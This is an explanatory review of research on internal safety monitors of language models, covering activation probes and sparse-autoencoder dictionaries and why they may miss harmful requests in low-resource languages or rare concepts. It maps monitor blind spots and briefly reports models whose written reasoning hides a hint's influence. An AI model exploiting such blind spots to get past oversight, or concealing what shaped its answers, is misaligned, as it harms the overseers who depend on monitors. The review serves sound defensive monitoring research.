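# Do internal monitors of AI models work worse on inputs that are rare in training data?

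## What are internal monitors, and what counts as working worse?

A large language model is trained on a very large body of text. As it processes an input and writes a response, it computes long lists of numbers. An internal monitor is a second, much smaller program that takes these numbers as input and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers from earlier examples of something unwanted, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a false answer.

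Models and monitors both learn from examples, and some kinds of example are much rarer than others. The web has far more text in English than in Yoruba, and far more about Paris than about a provincial town in Chad. A monitor that works well on average may therefore work badly for particular languages, places, groups of people or concepts. Testing this takes care, because an input can be rare in several senses and a monitor can fail in several ways.

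### Activations and probes

A model's tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens per word is called the tokenizer's fertility, and it varies by language. A common word may be one token in one language and four or five in another. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations.

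A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from them. In its basic form it computes a logistic score,

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is an activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The function σ converts w · x + b into a score between 0 and 1. A developer finds w and b by running labelled examples through the model and adjusting both until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. An activation monitor is a probe, or a similar tool for reading activations, that runs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

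A model produces activations for every token in a prompt, and designers differ over how to combine them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline a linear probe that averages the scores of all tokens at one layer in the middle of the model. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, so they also test probes that keep only the highest-scoring stretch of tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use a recurrent probe, which carries a running memory from token to token but is still small, with about 350,000 parameters.

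Some directions need hardly any fitting. The harmfulness direction, for example, is the average activation over a set of harmful prompts minus the average over a set of harmless prompts. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) scale this direction to length one and use its dot product with a prompt's activation as a harmfulness score.

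### Feature dictionaries

Whoever builds a probe has to choose the property in advance. A feature dictionary requires no such choice. It is a large set of directions, learned without labels, whose sparse combinations approximate activations. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained for Google's Gemma 3 models, the encoding and decoding steps are

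f = g(E x + c)

x̂ = D f + d

and training minimises the average, over many activations, of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. The function g sets every entry below a learned cutoff to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. E, D, c and d are learned. In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of x the dictionary fails to reproduce, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" to the more common "feature" because the directions an autoencoder learns may not be the ones the model itself uses.

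Other dictionaries enforce sparsity differently. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 largest entries of f. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalises the total strength of the active latents instead of their number. Its largest dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, of which on average fewer than 300 were active per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error was up to 35%.

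A latent is alive if it ever activates, and otherwise dead. In practice, researchers have to choose how many tokens to check. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would almost certainly count as dead under that test, even if it worked well.

A dictionary becomes a monitor when a developer watches particular latents or trains a probe on f instead of x. Spanioli and David (2026) note in *GateWatch* that nobody can interpret the inputs to a probe on raw activations, while a probe on latents has interpretable inputs but often has to keep a large encoder in memory. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction also carries less information about a token than the original activation did. However, Templeton and colleagues note that a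 dictionary is trained once and yields millions of candidate directions, whereas each new probe may need its own labelled data.

### Why developers monitor activations

The most obvious reason to use internal monitors is cost. The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of running a model if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds very little, because the monitored model already computes its activations to answer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes cost about a million times less to run than medium-sized language models that performed about as well. Google DeepMind already uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

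Developers also hope internal monitors will catch things that the text does not show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines reasoning models that received misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the answer nor the written reasoning before it acknowledged the hint. In those cases a text monitor has little evidence of the hint's influence, but the activations might still contain some.

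How much information activations carry beyond the text is less clear than it once seemed. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had access to the original run, while others had only a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the exchange, reformatted it or changed the system prompt. These edits changed the model's internal computation but kept the content much the same. The monitors with the original run did consistently but only slightly better. Low cost is therefore a stronger argument for activation monitors than access to the original computation.

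### Three data sets in which an input can be rare

The model's pretraining data is the text from which it first learns language. Developers rarely publish its composition, so researchers use proxies. Aziz and colleagues sort 23 languages into three resource tiers by each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
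| Medium-resource | 0.1 to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

This proxy is rough because Common Crawl assigns each HTML page to its main detected language, which hides passages in a second language, and because a developer may filter or reweight the crawl before training on it. Researchers also disagree on the tiers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) criticises earlier work by Wang and colleagues for grouping Polish, Thai and Yoruba together as mid- and low-resourced, when Polish and Thai have far more language technology. In the table above, these three languages fall into three different tiers. The 2026 paper uses another scale, from class 0 to class 5, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020. A "low-resource" result in one study may therefore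 concern languages that count as well supported in another. Places, dialects and concepts have no standard scale of this kind.

Researchers choose the dictionary's training data separately from the model's, and it is usually a much smaller body of text. The Qwen Team sampled theirs from the company's own pretraining data. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, with no chat transcripts. McDougall and colleagues began with text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data, then adapted the dictionaries for the chat versions of the models using prompts from two open collections of conversations. Dictionaries can also differ sharply in the languages they are trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses a Llama dictionary trained on a multilingual web corpus and Gemma 2 dictionaries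 trained mainly on English.

The clearest example is *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which uses two sets of dictionaries for each model. One set was trained on 2.1 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and the other on 2.1 billion tokens split evenly among 21 languages, or about 100 million each. The model is the same in both cases, but a language can be absent from one dictionary's training data and make up a twenty-first of the other's. This matters because the loss is an average over the training text, so a pattern that occurs very rarely there has very little influence on which latents the autoencoder learns.

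The probe's labelled examples come last, and developers usually have to write, buy or generate them. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model write theirs and told it to vary tone, length, language and style. Alfano and colleagues assembled over a million labelled chunks of conversation from automated attacks on models and from outside vendors. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Easy negatives are harmless prompts that look nothing like an attack, such as a request for a recipe. Hard negatives are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. For example, Kramár and colleagues include a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a known software flaw. A probe trained only on easy negatives may learn to flag hacking vocabulary.

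An input can be rare in one of these data sets and common in another. French is plentiful in most pretraining data but absent from the examples of a probe trained only on English. Using that probe on French is cross-lingual transfer. If a developer translates every labelled example into Yoruba, Yoruba will still be rare in the pretraining data. The distinction matters in practice because adding labelled examples is easy, retraining a dictionary is harder, and retraining a model is far harder still.

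### Measuring a monitor

Studies of internal monitors often use two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case, such as a harmful prompt, scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors with the original run beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 in AUROC. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't measure how a monitor performs at a particular threshold.

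Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate does show this. It is the share of harmful cases caught when the threshold is set so that a fixed share of harmless cases trigger alarms. Alfano and colleagues allow alarms on at most 5% of harmless conversations, and McKenzie and colleagues report recall at 1%. The permitted rate has to be low because harmful requests are uncommon. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every harmful request. Monitors can also look much better by AUROC than by recall. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a 1% false-alarm rate their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

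Choosing the threshold is called calibration. Kramár and colleagues choose the value that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. However the threshold is chosen, the expected false-alarm rate holds only for inputs that resemble the validation data.

### Four ways a monitor can fail

Suppose a monitor built on English examples misses many harmful requests in Khmer. The model may not encode whether a Khmer request is harmful. If its activations on harmful and harmless Khmer prompts do not differ systematically, no monitor that reads activations can tell them apart, and the model itself would have to be trained differently. It is hard to prove that the signal is absent, though, because a linear probe that scores 0.5, or chance, shows only that one direction at one layer carries no usable signal.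 Another direction, another layer or a nonlinear probe might still reveal it.

A missing latent is a different problem. The activations may carry the distinction even though the dictionary has no latent for it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. This affects only monitors built on the dictionary, and a probe on the raw activations can still work. The natural test is to compare probes on the raw activations with probes on the dictionary's latents, using the same prompts.

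Separation is weak when the model encodes the property in Khmer along a somewhat different direction from the one the probe learned in English. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless inputs then overlap, and AUROC falls. A new probe trained on Khmer examples would do better, but retraining wouldn't help if the model didn't encode the property in Khmer at all.

Finally, the scores may shift. For example, harmful Khmer prompts might still score higher than harmless ones, but if both groups score lower than their English counterparts, the harmful ones may no longer reach the old threshold. An upward shift would instead cause many false alarms.

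An invented example shows how the effects of weak separation and shifted scores differ. Before σ is applied, the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless English prompts and 2.33 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of the harmless English prompts.

| Case | AUROC | Recall at the English threshold | False alarms at the English threshold | Recall after resetting the threshold to 1% false alarms |
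|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Weak separation: harmful prompts centre on 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Shifted scores: both curves move down by 1 | 0.95 | 16% | 0.04% | 50% |

Recall at the English threshold collapses in both of the lower rows, so a study that reported only this measure could not tell them apart. A new threshold fully restores performance when the scores have shifted, but doesn't help when separation is weak. Pooling languages also largely hides the failure. Mixing equal numbers of prompts from the English row and the shifted row gives an overall AUROC of about 0.93, even though the monitor misses five out of six harmful prompts in the shifted language.

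## Do feature dictionaries miss rare concepts?

A feature dictionary trained on a model's activations can lack a latent for a concept even when the model can give detailed information about it. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of individual streets in many areas. Yet they could find latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest of the three dictionaries they trained for that model.

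This is a problem for any developer who builds a monitor by watching particular latents. London boroughs matter little for safety, but the name of an uncommon toxin or a slur against a small minority may be just as rare. The gaps follow a pattern, and a concept's frequency explains much of it, so developers can do more than check for gaps one by one.

### The completeness test

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary covered a concept by giving the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which latents were active on the final token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five most active latents responded to. A human rater then counted the concept as covered if any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. For example, a latent for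 mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, narrowly qualified, but one for such physicists with Feynman as just one example did not.

The 60% figure is an estimate. If the right latent came sixth, or if its explanation was too vague, the rater would record a gap where there was none.

The researchers then tested what determines coverage, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies. To measure frequency, they counted how often each name appeared with a space on either side in a proxy for the dictionary's training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not have one. Larger dictionaries had latents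 for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which coverage began was similar in all four categories.

In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table shows the frequency this rule gives for each of the three dictionaries, based on the share of its latents that were dead.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | Even odds for a concept that appears slightly less often than |
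|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept rises gradually, along an S-shaped curve, as the concept becomes more common. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide once frequency is multiplied by the number of alive latents. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion alive latents. Adding latents is an inefficient way to reach that number, at least with the 2024 training method, because the largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones.

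The count of alive latents is uncertain near the largest dictionary's cutoff. A latent that fired at random once per 12 million tokens on average would have about a 43% chance of never firing during the 10-million-token test for dead latents.

### Why common concepts get latents first

A simple model of how a dictionary divides up its latents predicts this pattern. It comes from Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Here a feature is a pattern in the model's own activations, as distinct from a latent. Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which feature i is present, and let nᵢ be the number of latents that the dictionary devotes to it. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is present, counting both reconstruction error and the cost of active latents. If each latent serves a single feature and the features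 do not interfere with one another, the expected loss is

L = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

where N is the total number of latents. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features so that this sum is as small as possible.

The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present at a fixed strength. When the feature is present, the loss on it is 1 if it has no latent. One latent reproduces it perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and further latents don't reduce it any more. Since λ is the same for every feature, the loss is lowest when the N most common features get one latent each and the rest get none.

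Getting from this ordering to the rule in the table requires assuming that feature frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under this law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so pᵢ = C / i for some constant C. The rarest feature with a latent then has frequency C / N. Doubling the number of latents halves this cutoff, which matches the scaling Templeton and colleagues observed, and a C slightly below 1 would put the cutoff slightly below 1 / N. They only speculate about the link to Zipf's law, and nobody has measured C for the features of a real model. If frequencies fell more steeply with rank, the cutoff would fall faster than 1 / N.

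The model also predicts a sharp cutoff, whereas the measured curve is gradual. This is unsurprising because, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, real features overlap and real latents sometimes capture part of what other latents represent. These details don't change the main implication for monitoring, which is that a dangerous concept gets no priority over a harmless one of the same frequency, because the loss accounts for how often a concept occurs but not for how much harm it could do.

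### An example from a small language

A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding the rule could be for a low-resource language. Suppose the language makes up 0.05% of the dictionary's training data, and a concept appears once per 100,000 tokens of text in that language. The frequency of the concept in that language, as a share of all the data, is

0.0005 × 0.00001 = 0.000000005,

or once in 200 million tokens. A latent specific to the concept in that language would have even odds of existing only in a dictionary with about 200 million alive latents. That is about 17 times as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total would have to be about 570 million.

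If one latent instead serves all languages, and the concept is equally common in each, the concept appears once in 100,000 tokens overall and about 100,000 alive latents would be enough. The number actually needed depends on how much languages share latents, which varies by language and layer.

The amount of training data matters too. Google trained the larger dictionaries in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, on about 8 billion tokens. In that much text, the concept in the example would appear about 40 times in the small language. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features. A developer would then have to enlarge both the dictionary and its training set.

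### Common features that absorb latents

The features discussed so far each need only one latent, but some features may have several dimensions. For example, the time of year could correspond to a position on a circle, which no single direction can describe. Researchers call such features manifolds.

Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent covered a short arc, and together the latents covered the whole circle. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, until the loss levelled off at dozens of latents. With hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

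Common manifolds and rare concepts therefore compete for latents. In an invented example, a manifold is present on 10% of tokens and its loss falls as n^(−0.05), which is about the slope measured in the paper for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. The 10,000th latent on this manifold would still lower the expected loss almost four times as much as the first latent for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, so an optimal dictionary would keep refining the manifold.

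In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were discrete. There, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. More generally, suppose feature frequency falls with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to that feature. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find about five times as many features.

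Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, since they know neither exponent for real models. Their best evidence against it comes from manifolds where the feature's strength varies, which they consider more realistic than a hollow sphere, where the strength is always the same. When the strength varied, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. This suggests that a circle would use up about four latents and leave the rest for other features.

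They also looked for signs of tiling in real dictionaries, where it should produce many latents with almost identical directions. Gemma Scope dictionaries had few such latents. Some contained between 10 and 100 latents with a near-identical neighbour, but in the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. An image model had a larger share of close neighbours, although simple duplication could explain that. Absorption by manifolds is therefore a possible additional reason for gaps, but the discrete case predicts that dictionaries will miss rare concepts even without it.

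### Missing features in a dictionary with enough room

The allocation model assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary. In practice, training can leave out rare features even when a latent is available for each one.

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers use artificial activations to test whether dictionaries miss rare ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of them. The rarest feature appeared in about three in a million samples and the most common in about six in a hundred. The researchers trained four types of dictionary, each with 3,200 latents, and all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values for each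 input, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

In a second run, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so uneven frequencies account for its fall to 43%. The other three types did badly in this run too, so their failure has some other cause as well. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, though all three types explained about 67% of the variance. A developer who checked only the share of variance explained, a standard measure of quality, would notice neither problem.

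One reason for the bias is that dictionaries learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the same error takes longer to correct when the feature is rarer. If the frequencies of 10,000 features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least 10,000 times as long as the fastest to improve by the same proportion under ordinary gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used to train many dictionaries, adjusts step sizes automatically, but under the paper's simplifying assumptions the slowest direction still takes at least 100 times as long.

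Vafaii and colleagues propose a training method, BeFOND, that divides out the frequency factor. They tested it on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 features. With as many latents as features, BeFOND detected the least common quarter of features better than every other method they tried. It also did better on real activations from Gemma 2. With about 524,000 latents, classifiers limited to one latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for the best competing method with the same training budget.

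These results are encouraging but do not yet show that the method would find something like a missing London borough. The lowest base frequency in the benchmark is once in 2,000 samples, about 6,000 times the cutoff frequency for the largest Claude dictionary. The Gemma results are averages over many concepts, and there are no separate results for rare ones. BeFOND also needs more computation because it works out the active latents in repeated steps instead of a single pass.

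### Rare latents are less stable

Some rare concepts get a latent, but a developer may not get the same one after retraining the dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents several times on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, changing only the random starting weights. They paired latents from different runs to maximize total similarity, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

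| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest and most common groups are small, but similarity increases from each group to the next. Latents in less similar pairs also tend to represent different concepts. A language model wrote explanations for the latents in each pair and rated how alike the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1.

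Song and colleagues attribute the instability to how dictionaries divide their latents among features. In an artificial test, they sorted 800 features into ten clusters of 80, made some clusters more common than others, and trained a dictionary with only 80 latents. Each cluster's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, a cluster ten times as common as another gets about 25 times as many latents. The most common cluster would get about 38 of the 80 latents, and the rarest would get one or two. With so few latents for so many features, separate training runs can easily learn different features.

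An alarm attached to a rare latent may therefore stop working when a developer retrains the dictionary. The new dictionary might have no equivalent latent, or its closest match might respond to something else. An alarm attached to a common latent is more likely to keep working.

Rare concepts can also be harder to match to latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared dictionaries for image models with human labels on photographs of birds. One label was for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. The researchers picked the group of up to three latents that best matched this label, but none of the four images that activated the group most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this to the concept's rarity. This is one illustrative example from a dictionary with only 256 latents,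 so it is much weaker evidence than the completeness test.

Rarity does not make every known fault worse. In absorption, a general latent sometimes fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. *C²R* (2026) measured absorption for 26 latents that detect the letters of the alphabet in Gemma 2. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those of common letters such as C and S. If anything, absorption increased slightly with frequency. However, even the rarest letters are very common by the standards of the completeness test, so this result is weak evidence about concepts near the cutoff.

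### Several latents can carry one concept

A concept without a latent of its own may still be identifiable from a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which can be identified by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with a latent for places in New York State.

In their comparison of dictionary sizes, for example, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The smallest dictionary still covered these narrower concepts with its one broad latent. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest one.

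Klotz and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. For each label, they built a group of latents one at a time, always adding the latent that best explained the remaining examples. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the human labels better than the best single latent. When groups could include up to 20 latents, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five.

How much a missing latent matters depends on the monitor's design. A monitor that relies on a single latent for a concept can't work if that latent doesn't exist, and substituting a broader latent will cause false alarms on related harmless text. A probe trained on all the latents can learn to detect the concept from a combination of them, if the developer has enough labelled examples of it.

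But combining latents recovers only part of what is lost. In the bird experiments, even groups of latents did much worse than linear probes trained directly on the image model's activations. The activations contained information about the labels that no small group of latents captured, as we would expect if the loss came from the dictionary rather than the model.

### The model's data or the dictionary's?

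The completeness test has another limitation, which its authors point out. The dictionaries' training text resembled Claude's own, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. A missing latent could therefore mean either that the dictionary saw too few examples of the concept or that the model never formed a clear direction for it.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, all open models whose training data they could search. They looked at about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's activation for the subject (France) to its activation for the answer (Paris). They then used the map to edit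 the activation for one subject to try to make the model give another subject's answer. The share of edits that worked, which they call causality, indicates how well a linear map describes what the model does.

Causality rose with the number of times that a subject and its answer appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82 in the larger OLMo model. It was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together, on average, more than about 1,000 to 2,000 times for the two larger models and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. These thresholds applied both early and late in training, so causality depended on how often the model had seen the pairs, not on how far its training had progressed.

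The most informative exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. These star and constellation pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still gave the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples first, but causality was only 44%. The model evidently encoded this information in a form that one linear map described poorly.

The constellation result shows that a model can answer questions correctly without a simple linear structure in its activations. Claude can list every London borough, but its activations may not contain a direction for each one, so a missing latent doesn't prove that the dictionary failed to find a direction. If some boroughs have no direction, a dictionary might never find a latent for them, even if it were larger or trained on specialised data.

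The link is indirect, however, because Merullo and colleagues measured maps between pairs of concepts, whereas a latent is a direction for one concept. Their results are also correlations from three models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to hold the model fixed and change only the dictionary's training data. The paired dictionaries in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, one trained on English and the other on 21 languages, allow that comparison for languages.

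## Do feature dictionaries describe low-resource languages less faithfully?

There are good reasons to expect feature dictionaries to describe low-resource languages less faithfully, but a limited search found no study that measured this directly. Indirect evidence suggests that dictionaries trained mostly on English lose some information about other languages, but it does not show how much they lose for the rarest languages.

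### What a direct test would measure

The test requires one dictionary and parallel text, the same sentences in every language. Without parallel text, a dictionary might look worse in Khmer only because the Khmer sample covered harder topics. FLORES-200, a set of English sentences translated into 200 languages, would be suitable.

For each language, a researcher would first calculate the share of the variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce,

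U = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − m‖²,

where both sums run over all tokens in that language and m is the average activation in that language. Dividing by the variance makes languages comparable even if activations vary more in one than in another. Using each language's own average also means that the dictionary gets no credit for merely recognising the language.

The next measurement is the loss after substitution. The researcher replaces x with x̂ at one layer, runs the rest of the model, and records how much worse its next-token predictions become. This matters because even a small error in x̂ can make predictions much worse if it lies along a direction the model relies on. The researcher should sum the loss over whole sentences, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

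A monitor depends on particular latents, so the test should also check how reliably they fire. The researcher could pick a latent that responds to explosives in English, then count how often it fires on translated sentences that do and don't mention explosives. If the latent doesn't fire on Khmer sentences about explosives but a probe on the raw activations still detects them, the problem is in the dictionary.

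The search found no published table of these measurements by language for any dictionary, including Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, although one may exist. Making one should not take much work. *Multilingual Steering by Design* already combines parallel text with paired dictionaries. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran parallel text in ten languages through existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

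### Weaker activations in Gemma

One study compares latents across languages, but it measures how strongly they activate, not how faithfully they describe the input. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They took short English phrases that strongly activated a latent, machine-translated them into nine languages, and recorded how strongly the same latent activated on each translation.

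The high-resource group was English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, and the medium- to low-resource group was Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi. Average activations were 26.27% lower in the second group at layer 6, where the gap was widest, and 19.89% lower at layer 25, the last layer.

A latent can activate more weakly in one language without describing it less faithfully. Suppose that the activation for an English phrase contains 10 units of some direction and the activation for its Malayalam translation contains 7. A perfect dictionary would give the latent those same values, with no reconstruction error in either language. Fidelity would suffer if, for example, the latent's cutoff were 8, because the encoder would then set the Malayalam value to zero and all 7 units would end up in the reconstruction error. An alarm that required a value of 9 or more would miss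 the Malayalam phrase in either case, so the weaker activation could matter for monitoring even if the dictionary were perfect.

The choice of phrases probably exaggerates the gap, however. Sin and colleagues kept only English phrases that reached at least 80% of the latent's maximum, which gives English a head start, and English is one of the five high-resource languages. Suppose that activations in all nine other languages were the same fraction r of the English value. The gap between the two groups would still be

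(1 − r) / (1 + 4r),

which is 23% for r = 0.4. A gap of the size they found could therefore arise without any difference between, say, Spanish and Hindi.

The other languages also differed from one another, with the largest gaps in Malayalam and Marathi. But the researchers acknowledge that machine translation may also be worse for these languages. In addition, some latents respond to English spelling or grammar, so they should not activate on Malayalam text.

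Sin and colleagues blame the model rather than the dictionary, but their evidence fits either explanation. In the intermediate layers, the raw activations for most languages had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those for English. That the latents differ so much despite this similarity suggests the dictionary may be the cause. But activations from the same model often share a large component, which can keep the similarity high even when the informative part differs.

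The researchers also fine-tuned the model to bring latent activations in other languages closer to the English ones. Malayalam activations at layer 20 rose by 88%, but this evidently did little to help the model with Malayalam. Its accuracy in the language rose by 1.4 points on one benchmark and fell by 2.4 and 4.0 points on two others, and all the scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

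### Languages inside and outside the training data

Another approach, possible with the Llama dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, is to compare languages that were common in the dictionaries' training data with languages that were not. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained these dictionaries on a sample of web documents that was 74% English and the rest German, Spanish, French and Italian. Other languages presumably appeared only in stray passages.

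A search for language-specific latents in 15 languages found 540 among about 2 million latents. To qualify, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

The five training languages all had fewer than the other ten. German, for example, had 13, while Russian had 26.

This doesn't mean that the dictionaries describe Russian better than German. Common patterns get latents first, so a dictionary trained on a lot of English can learn many narrow latents that fail the 10% test because each fires on only a few English tokens. The researchers suggest this explanation for English, and it may also apply to the other four languages. A language with little training text might instead get a few broad latents that fire on almost anything written in it. Overlap between related languages could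 also lower the count, since a latent that fires on both Spanish and Italian is specific to neither. However, Portuguese is closely related to both and still had a higher count than either.

The result does show that a dictionary can learn to recognise languages that barely appear in its training data. Counting active latents identified the language of a text almost as accurately as a standard classifier did. But all 15 languages have a substantial presence on the web, and none is as rare as Yoruba or Khmer. Recognising a language is also much easier than representing what a sentence in it means.

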